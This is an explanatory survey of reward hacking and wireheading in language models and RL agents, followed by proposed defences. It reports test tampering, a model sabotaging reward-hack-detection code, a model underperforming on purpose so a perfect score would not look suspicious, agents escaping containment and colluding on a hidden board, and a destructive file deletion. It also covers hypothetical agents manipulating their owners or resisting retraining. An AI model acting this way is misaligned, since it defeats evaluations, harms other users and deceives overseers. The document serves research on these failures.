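A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Choosing a token is an action, and the text so far is the state. A *grader* usually gives a single reward after the whole answer is written. Training then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. Many models also work as software agents that can run commands and edit files before they submit anything.

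The grader may be a second model that predicts people's judgements, a program that runs tests on the answer, or the model itself. To get a score it hasn't earned, a model that can only send text to its grader has to look for flaws in the grader. A model that works on the same computer as its tests may be able to edit them, and a model that grades itself chooses its own score.

| What the model does | Class |
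|---|---|
| Writes a program that prints the expected answers to known tests | Reward gaming |
| Edits the tests or the grading code | Reward-function tampering |
| Gives a falsified log to a grader that relies on it | Input tampering |
| Gives its own bad answer full marks, when the marks are its reward | Reward tampering |
| Keeps using one correct method and drops the others | Narrowing only |

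*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses programming tasks that leave the first two cheats open. It looks for cheating with tests hidden from the agent, a check for edits to the test files, and a language model as judge. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. Most other studies count gaming and tampering together as "reward hacking" or "cheating", so their totals are only upper limits on tampering.

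MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes the written reasoning of an OpenAI model in training, which noticed that the tests only called the main function and checked what it returned. The model decided to report success immediately whenever the input was empty. This is gaming, because the tests still ran as written. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores on the evaluator's tasks by exploiting bugs in its scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. The same models disavowed such strategies when asked, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the cheating.

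### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting's lemma gives conditions under which tampering beats every honest action. It predicts that a model will give itself full marks if those marks are its reward. To test this, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. For the summaries, "accuracy" was a ROUGE score, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

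Africa and Ting compared three conditions:

- In *Control*, the model only did the task, and its reward was its true accuracy.
- In *Honest*, the model also graded its answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In *Selfgrade*, the model's grade was its reward.

The Selfgrade and Control conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the model's control over its reward. On summarisation, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 in the Selfgrade condition, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20.

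Separating the grade from the reward helped less than those figures suggest. Africa and Ting measured *grade inflation*, the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and still about 0.55 in the Honest condition, so separation removed only about two-fifths of it. The rest was ordinary overconfidence, since a high grade did not raise the model's reward there. On sentiment, inflation was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward, and close to zero or negative when it was not. Models seem to inflate their grades most on tasks where a good answer is hardest to define.

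Tampering didn't always displace the task. Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while still inflating its grades.

Once every answer gets full marks, the model can't learn which answers are good. The training method, REINFORCE, compares each reward with a running average of recent rewards. If every reward is 1, the average also becomes 1, the difference is 0, and the update doesn't change the policy. The model may keep writing varied summaries, but a good one no longer affects what it writes next. This loss of exploration doesn't depend on the model calculating whether exploring is worthwhile.

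The experiment used small models and the simplest form of tampering. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when those grades don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

### From small cheats to larger ones

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty. Early on, the model earned reward by agreeing with the user's politics. Later, it could earn reward by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then put it in an environment it had never trained in, where it could edit a copy of the code that computed its reward.

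The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those trials it also edited the tests that would have exposed the change. A model that hadn't gone through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials.

The rate is low, but no training step had ever rewarded the model for this act. The computations that training strengthened evidently produced more than the cheats it rewarded, so Turner's argument that training strengthens only the computations already guiding an agent offers limited reassurance. However, the researchers had rewarded dishonesty at every stage, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to this behavior.

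In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied a setting closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because those cheats worked on them. One cheat made the program exit with the code for success before any test could fail, which is tampering because the result no longer depends on the tests.

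As the model learned to cheat on tests, it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials. After further training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

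The documents made the cheats easy to find, so the study is better evidence about the effects of learning to cheat than about how readily models learn to do it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Anthropic published research with a similar result in August 2026.

### Whether a model follows its grader

A trained model is *reward-seeking* if it chooses its behaviour based on what it predicts its grader will reward. It can do this without tampering with the grader. Good performance alone doesn't show whether a model is reward-seeking or doing what its developers intend.

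In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a way to separate the two. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how much its behaviour changed. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would not have worked well, because models may recognise the prompt as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one such prompt as a test and submitted code in the style users preferred.

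The researchers instead trained models on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, written as if a certain belief were true. They used about 4,600 documents for each set of beliefs. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on that information, so the trained model had no example to imitate.

Suppose that the documents describe a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code, and the model starts using them. It may want to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like double quotation marks as well. The researchers removed this ambiguity by giving the grader an opponent. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted double quotation marks and users wanted single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use double quotation marks, the measure is

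Δ = logit R(grader wants double) − logit R(grader wants single)

where logit R is ln[R/(1 − R)]. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Taking logarithms allows for the fact that a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

They first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

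The main experiment covered four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The researchers made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was compared with. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so greater responsiveness to whatever the model read could not alone explain the growth. The trend was strong on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

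The researchers then replaced quotation marks with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping its promise and completing its coding assignment. The table shows how often two of the checkpoints broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in logits |
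|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded completing the task, it broke the promise about as often as it had before this extra training. It almost never did so when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Results were similar in a second test, in which the model faced trouble unless it falsified regulatory reports. An evaluator who saw the late checkpoint keep its promises while it believed that honesty was rewarded could easily mistake it for an honest model.

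Results from two further models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, link reward-seeking to tampering. Redwood Research had trained both on coding tasks, where they learned to pass by modifying the test files. On one matter of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to tamper. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned test files, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than modifying those files.

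These results weaken the claim that training rarely leads a model to care about reward, but they don't settle the matter on Turner's terms. Turner's "reward optimizer" would take reward without completing its task, whereas the model in the promise experiment earned the grader's approval by completing it. The evidence of a rise during training also comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks.

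Other models show signs of reward-seeking too. The same paper cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Another Anthropic report describes a Claude Mythos model that gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

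### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, launched a public comparison of cheating by 20 models at the start of December 2026. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In the table, the figures for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models come from the tracker, and the others come from Faisal's report on it.

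| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with public weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the best few models could easily change. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between them and the worst models.

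"Cheating" here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This did harm, but the agent did not tamper with the scorer. The rate of tampering may therefore be far below the rates in the table.

A model may also cheat less because it recognises a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. On peralice's wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%,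 although the two were level in Gray Swan's tests. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but the disagreement between the two sets of tests suggests that a cheating rate depends on the tasks as well as the model.

The same caution applies to comparisons over time. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested 13 models from four developers, found reward hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests broke the rules, with GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had recorded for any public model in one of its standard set-ups. It had included exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate of 1.1% five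 months later comes from different tasks, so it may not reflect an improvement.

Reinforcement learning itself seems to contribute to specification gaming, a term close to reward gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that training in step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. Models also gamed more often overall with a larger reasoning budget, though this varied between environments.

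Reports from outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. An automatic classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the incidents, and the counts can't be converted into rates without knowing how many tasks went well.

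The most serious known case happened during a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents escaped the isolated system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

Agents that communicate can learn cheats from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and they were told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

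Rejecting the cheat offered little protection. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An agent can therefore pick up a shortcut through reading, even if it would never have found it by exploring.

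### Narrowing without cheating

Training can also make a model less varied when the reward is correct and the model does nothing wrong. Suppose a model knows three methods for a type of problem. It uses method A 60% of the time and method B 20% of the time, and both always give the right answer. It uses method C for the remaining 20%, and C always fails. The average reward is 0.8. Under the simple rule described earlier, in which a score changes in proportion to π(a) × (r(a) − r̄), the changes are

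A: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

B: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

C: 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16

A's score rises three times as fast as B's, although B is just as good, because the model already used A three times as often. If the program multiplies these changes by 5 before adding them to the scores, the new probabilities are about 77%, 17% and 6%. The model now gets 94% of its answers right instead of 80%, but it is less likely to use B, which never fails. Its policy entropy has dropped from 0.95 to 0.68. The drawback appears only when the model meets a problem that B could solve and A can't.

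Cui and colleagues found a regular relation between variety and accuracy in a 2025 paper, *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models from several families on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Unless they took steps to preserve entropy, accuracy R and policy entropy H followed the curve

R = −a × eᴴ + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each case. As H falls to 0, eᴴ falls to 1 and accuracy levels off at b − a. The model has then used up its variety and stops improving. In their runs, about three-quarters of both the fall in entropy and the gain in accuracy came in the first twelfth of training.

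In the same year, Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the models they had started from. The trained models were more often right on the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both were given many attempts at each problem, as one would expect if training concentrates a model on methods it already tends to use.

### When the model's own agreement is the reward

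The narrowing becomes more dangerous if nothing outside the model checks which answers are right. In one form of self-training, a model answers each question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. This method needs no answer key, yet *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) used it to raise a small mathematics model's accuracy on a set of hard competition problems from 12.9% to 40.2%.

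An invented example shows where such gains come from. On 70 of 100 questions, a model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, it gives one particular wrong answer 70% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 51%. If an answer has a probability p of more than one half, it nearly always wins the vote when the sample is large. The average reward is then about p, and the answer's score rises in proportion to

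p × (1 − p)

which stays positive until p reaches 1. The model ends up giving its favourite answer every time, so its accuracy rises to 70%. It is also now certain of 30 wrong answers, and the vote can never correct them because no other answer appears.

A model can get perfect agreement more easily by giving every question the same answer. Shafayat and colleagues observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). At first, rewards from majority votes improved their models about as much as rewards from an answer key. With longer training, the models learned to give the same final answer to every question, so their self-assigned reward approached the maximum while their real accuracy collapsed.

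Using the model's confidence as its reward has the same weakness. Suppose that the reward for answer a is ln p(a), the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives to that answer. The average reward is

Σ p(a) ln p(a) = −H

so the model maximises its reward by reducing its entropy to zero. A right answer and a wrong one do equally well as long as the model never gives any other.

These cases are reward gaming because nothing falsifies the vote or the measurement of confidence. They differ from gaming a fixed test because the model's own behaviour sets the standard. They also differ from the self-grading experiment, where the model can write a different bad summary every time and still get full marks. Here the model has to agree with itself, so variety lowers its reward.

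### Settling too early

External rewards don't guarantee a wide search either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted a well-known set of nine small boards for testing AI safety into text. Five of the boards have both an observed reward and a hidden score for what the designer wants. The prompts told a model what was on the board, what it was on that board and which actions it could take, but not the goal.

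In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, and arrow tiles along the way give it reward. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile and back off, even after mentioning the oscillation in its written reasoning. It averaged 9.43 in observed reward and 12.66 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24.07 and 48.42 on the same measures. The loop yielded less observed reward than doing the task, although Çağatan and Zhao call it an exploit. It looks more like the model narrowed its behavior to the first thing that gave it reward, much as some of Metoyer's agents kept picking up and dropping a key.

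Another board, Tomato Watering, contains something like a delusion box, a tile that makes every tomato appear watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 on this board but a hidden score of 3.41, which is consistent with input tampering. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompts did not state the goal, so some of these failures might reflect confusion about the task. To check this, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half the Thinking model's score without that instruction.

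A high score can also be misleading. On a board that tests whether an agent resists interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score of 41.27 because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. That reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes got worse. They argue that a model that can already find a rewarding strategy when training begins will repeat it, so training strengthens that strategy before the model has tried a safer one. The pattern persisted with larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration, more precise credit for individual actions, and adjustments to an entropy bonus.

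However, exploration can't be the whole explanation on every board. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a hazardous area. The hidden score always includes a penalty for taking the shortcut, but the observed reward includes it only while a supervisor is present. A model that tried both routes with the supervisor away would learn, correctly, that the shortcut gives a higher observed reward.

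## Defences that change what the agent tries to maximise

More exploration can't protect an agent that maximises observed reward if tampering really does yield the most reward. Several proposals therefore change what the agent maximises. It still receives rewards or corrections, but it treats them as evidence about its goal, so forging them doesn't bring it any closer to achieving that goal.

### Learning what to value

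Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described an agent that starts out unsure of its own utility function. It has several candidates, and a rule chosen by the designers gives each candidate a probability after any history of actions and observations. The agent picks the action a that maximises

Σ P(h | a) Σ P(U | h) U(h)

The first sum is over possible future histories h, and the second is over candidate utility functions U. The agent therefore scores each future using what it would believe about its goal by then.

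A forum post, *value learners and wireheading*, explains why with the example of a drone delivering a sandwich. The drone thinks its customer is equally likely to be at home or at work. A correct delivery scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking where the customer is subtracts 0.1. If the drone judges plans by its present beliefs, it expects flying to either place to score 0.5 whether or not it asks, so asking only lowers the score by 0.1. If it judges them by the beliefs it will have after asking, the delivery scores 1 and the whole plan 0.9, so it asks. It needs no exploration bonus, because the information helps it deliver to the right place.

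The history h includes the agent's own actions, so if the household robot writes a perfect score into its memory, the history contains the act of writing as well as the score. A good rule gives such a score no weight, but good rules are hard to design when the evidence comes from people. The post suggests asking whether the agent would gain by pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains. The agent might gain if people supply the updates to its utility function and it can influence them.

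*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that an agent with this kind of influence may accept a result that is certain to be worse by every candidate's standard. In an invented example, the household robot's owner will ask for cleaning if left alone, but the robot could spend part of the day persuading the owner to ask for cooking:

| What the robot does | Day's score for cleaning | Day's score for cooking | What the owner asks for | Score the robot counts |
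|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the owner alone | 0.6 | 0.9 | Cleaning | 0.6 |
| Persuades the owner | 0.5 | 0.8 | Cooking | 0.8 |

The robot chooses persuasion, although the day goes worse by both standards.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) had already set out conditions under which some agents have a reason to choose the values they learn, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that has no such reason. The forum post proposes a similar remedy. The agent predicts changes in its values with a model in which its actions can't affect the people who supply those values. The model doesn't have to be accurate. An agent that uses it still wants feedback, for example from practice rounds that don't count, but expects no gain from the button.

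These results are for an agent that considers every possible future. A real agent might look only a fixed number of steps ahead, which creates a new problem. The post compares it to someone who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due after that. In two years they will start worrying about repayment, so they have a reason to act now to keep themselves from worrying later. A value learner with a limited horizon may sabotage its own later planning in the same way.

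### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent first infer a model of the world from its history and then compute utility from the model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

Here q is the most probable model and z is a possible history of the model's internal variables. The household robot would score its estimate of how much dust is on the floor, whatever its camera showed.

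One of Hibbard's examples has a variable that keeps its value, true or false, for four steps and then takes a random new one. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. It can see the variable, but it also has a simple delusion box that lets it set its own observation. Without the box, it can predict three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average is

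(3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875

With the box always on, Hibbard's agent can't see the variable, so its utility averages 0.5. An agent that earned utility for matching its *observation* would use the box, because it could set every observation to match its guess and average 1. Hibbard's agent has to match the variable itself, so it chooses not to use the box, though it might try it briefly to learn how the box works.

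The agent avoids distorting its observations because it needs to detect changes that it can't predict. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so using the box would neither help nor harm it.

Exploration partly depends on a separate training utility function that rewards learning. Hibbard gives the agent this function first because it can't compute its real utility until it has a model of its environment, then switches to the real function later. In a world that keeps changing, the agent might alternate between the two.

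The designer also has to describe the goal before knowing what the agent's model will look like. If the utility function is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, the agent must find parts of its model that match "John Smith" and "healthy". If it finds none, it fails or keeps looking. It may also learn a false model by coincidence, for instance if random events occur whenever it takes a certain action.

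In a later note, Hibbard argued that agents with poor models have simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. But a poor model can also bring back the incentive to tamper. For example, if the robot's model doesn't distinguish dust from a picture of dust, the robot will count covering the camera as cleaning.

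Even a perfect model may not be enough, because sensors are part of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a utility function that values whatever the reward sensor reports. Although this function depends on the world's state, an agent maximising it would set the sensor to its maximum. The utility function must therefore also ignore the parts of the state that describe the sensor. Hibbard demonstrated the approach with two examples but did not prove that it works for a general class of agents.

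### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the main convenience of reinforcement learning, which is that people can reward good results without writing down a utility function. In their *value reinforcement learning*, the agent takes one action and the world enters a state s. A person or program with the true utility function, u*, judges the state and sends an *inner reward*, ř = u*(s). The agent doesn't see ř. It sees the observed reward

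r = dₛ(ř)

where dₛ is the self-delusion function described earlier, which leaves ř unchanged if the sensor is honest.

The agent has beliefs B about what will happen and beliefs C about the goal. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of then observing reward r. C(u) is the agent's credence that u is the true utility function. Summing C(u) over every u that gives state s the value r yields C(r | s), the probability that an accurate sensor would show r in that state.

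When a reward arrives, the agent rejects every candidate utility function that gives the state a different value. This isn't enough to prevent tampering, because after a forged reward of 1, the only candidates left are those that value the state at 1, so the agent rates the state highly. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further constraint, the agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

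They therefore allow an action only if, for every state it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The agent must expect to observe each reward with the same probability as it would from an honest sensor. The designer only needs to be able to get these probabilities from the agent, and doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering or find the part of a neural network that represents the sensor.

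In the chess example, the agent has two basic actions, one that leads to a neutral position and one that loses the game. The true utility function, u₁, assigns 0 to the neutral position and −1 to a loss. A rival function, u₂, also assigns 0 to the neutral position but assigns 1 to a loss. The agent gives u₁ a probability of 2/3 and u₂ a probability of 1/3. With either action, it can also fix its sensor reading at 1.

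| Option | Reward the agent expects to see | Reward it would expect from an honest sensor | Value without the constraint | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Loss, honest sensor | −1 (probability 2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1/3 | Yes |
| Loss, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | **1** | No |

Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, because a reward of 1 after a loss would convince it that u₂ is true. The constraint rules this out because the agent would be certain of seeing a reward that has a probability of only 1/3 under C. The agent then chooses the neutral position.

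More generally, the value of an allowed action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

summed over states and candidates. The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent can't gain by forging it. Allowed actions may change the agent's beliefs about its goal, but not in a direction it can predict. An honest loss would make it certain of u₂ with probability 1/3 and certain of u₁ with probability 2/3, so its average credence in u₂ would stay at 1/3. Fixing the sensor would raise that credence to 1. Everitt and Hutter took this idea from a principle of Armstrong's called *conservation of expected ethics*. They compare it to looking for milk: deciding to open the fridge should not change your belief that there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should.

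The constraint does not rule out every false sensor. In the neutral position, both candidates predict a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes, and so does one that reverses the sign of the reward. Everitt and Hutter say that these sensors would also pass after a loss, but this doesn't follow from their definition, because a reversed sensor would show 1 with probability 2/3, where C gives 1/3. If the two candidates were equally likely, the reversed sensor would pass, and the agent would learn the opposite of the truth from it. The agent would have no incentive to use this sensor, but might do so by accident.

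They also tested the idea on a toy model with 20 states, made from five situations and four sensor settings. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the highest reward, 3. Under most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states in which the sensor reported the reward accurately.

The result requires B and C to agree wherever the sensor is accurate. In the toy model, the agent worked out C for ten candidate utility functions from only two states where the designers knew the sensor was accurate. How to do this for a realistic set of candidates, and how much disagreement between B and C the method can tolerate, were open questions.

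The theorem also has little bearing on exploration, because it covers one action followed by one reward, and the agent never gets to use what it learns. Everitt and Hutter expect that an agent acting repeatedly would prefer unaltered evidence, since altering a signal can never make it more informative. They considered a simpler agent that maximises its current best guess of the utility function at each step, but that agent, like the realistic chess agent, would have a reason to avoid learning.

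### What the user wants, or would have said

Everitt and colleagues describe two designs for agents that act many times. In both, the reward function comes from a learning process whose expected result does not depend on what the agent does.

A *direct learning* agent maximises the intended reward, R(S; Θ_*), even though it never observes the intended settings Θ_*. On the board with one diamond and two rocks, suppose it believes the user is equally likely to want diamonds without rocks or rocks without diamonds. Without more information, its expected reward is 0 whatever it puts in the goal area. If it visits the user first, it will learn whether to bring the diamond, for 1 point per step, or both rocks, for 2. The visit raises its expected reward to 1.5 per step, so the agent goes to the user as soon as it can. It leaves the parameter tiles alone because flipping them wouldn't change what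 the user wants. It would also ignore any source of instructions that it knew to be unreliable.

To interpret the user's behaviour as evidence about the intended reward, the agent needs a *likelihood function*, which gives the probability of each thing the user might do under each possible goal. The agent can't learn this function from experience because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to supply it. A common choice assumes that users pursue their goals more or less rationally. This assumption doesn't describe data that the agent has tampered with, and an agent with the wrong likelihood function may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

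A *counterfactual* agent avoids this difficulty. It predicts what its implemented reward function would have become if it had followed some fixed, safe policy, and uses that function to score what it actually does. On the board, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a function that rewards diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Flipping the parameter tiles would change its real reward function but not the hypothetical one.

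This works only if the user responds to the agent according to stable rules that the agent can learn and that also hold in the hypothetical case. The agent may also ignore a real correction that would not have happened under the safe policy. Suppose the household robot's safe policy is to stay on its charger. If it starts blocking the front door with its bin and the owner objects, it could disregard the objection, because the owner would not have objected had the robot stayed on its charger.

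Both designs can need a lot of computation, but unlike agents that judge the future by their present reward function, they can prepare for corrections. An agent that is unsure what the user will ask for next has a reason to keep several options open, which may make it more careful about side effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by making the agent ignore possible changes to its *learning process*. It would then have no reason to stop the user from switching off learning and freezing the current reward function.

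### The reason to keep learning

Under their assumptions, these agents' only reason to influence what the user tells them is to make it more informative. Unlike a reward maximiser with a delusion box, they can still gain by asking a question or testing an uncertain interpretation. Standard theorems show that free information about the world never lowers the expected value of a decision, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a parallel result for learning about one's own values.

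But this incentive applies equally to good and bad ways of getting an answer. An agent that expects to gain 1.5 points per step from knowing what the user wants may wait for the user to finish lunch, or it may decide that it would lose too many points by waiting. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcibly interrogate the user. This would not be tampering, since the answers might be accurate. The user's distress would count against the plan only if the candidate reward functions penalised it. So even if the agent can't bias the learning process, it may still speed it up in harmful ways.

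The agent also has an incentive to explore only when what it learns could affect its decisions. Once it is sure that the user wants diamonds and it knows where to find them, it can stop exploring.

### When the inputs are false

A robot that has learned exactly what its owner wants may still judge its success from a false camera image. Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies for input tampering, and both can work alongside the designs already described.

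The first defence is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. On the version of the board with fake diamonds, the function could reward the agent only for going one step up, then right, and then stopping, so an agent that went to fetch a fake would lose its reward. Such a function exists whenever some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably completes the task. But a designer who knew the rule could program the agent to follow it, and a function this strict would penalise all exploration. In practice, the function would have to reward many different ways of completing the task, which makes it much harder to design.

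The second is *belief-based rewards*, a more general form of Hibbard's idea. The reward function receives the agent's beliefs about the world, and observations matter only as evidence for those beliefs. An agent trained to predict what it will see has a reason to keep track of the real diamonds on this board, because its view can become clear again. If it knows that it has taped a picture over its lens, it won't believe there is an extra diamond.

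The reward function must be able to read those beliefs, but further training can change how the agent represents them. One version of the agent might write 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first version would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its predictive model, which could mean resisting training that would improve it. It has no such incentive if it ignores future changes to its model.

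Scoring plans with the agent's current model also helps prevent it from writing a belief that earns reward into its own memory. A robot that plans this way can predict that the floor will still be dirty after the edit. However, its beliefs are based only on its history, so if nothing it could observe would distinguish a clean floor from a dirty one, no belief-based reward can either. The designer can encourage the agent to look by rewarding it only when success is clear.

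### Misreading the user

Evidence can still be wrong when an agent has no incentive to forge it. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, an agent tries to serve a person's preferences and learns them partly by watching what the person does. *CIRL Wireheading* (Everitt, writing as tom4everitt, 2017) gives a two-state counterexample to some people's argument that this would prevent wireheading because the agent uses its observations only as evidence.

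The agent can move to either state or let its supervisor choose. The supervisor prefers the first state. In the second, the supervisor tries to leave, but a sensory error makes the agent see the supervisor choosing to stay. The agent learns nothing about the second state from the supervisor's choices in the first, because neither choice leads there. The agent assumes its observations are accurate, so it infers that the supervisor prefers the second state, and after learning it always goes there.

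If the agent keeps misreading the supervisor's actions, more observation makes it more confident in the wrong preference. Suppose it starts out undecided and assumes that the supervisor chooses the preferred action 90% of the time. One misread action makes it 90% confident in the wrong preference, and three make it 99.9% confident. Everitt suggests that the agent could wait for several sources of evidence before trusting its estimate of a state, but a group of states could consistently mislead it.

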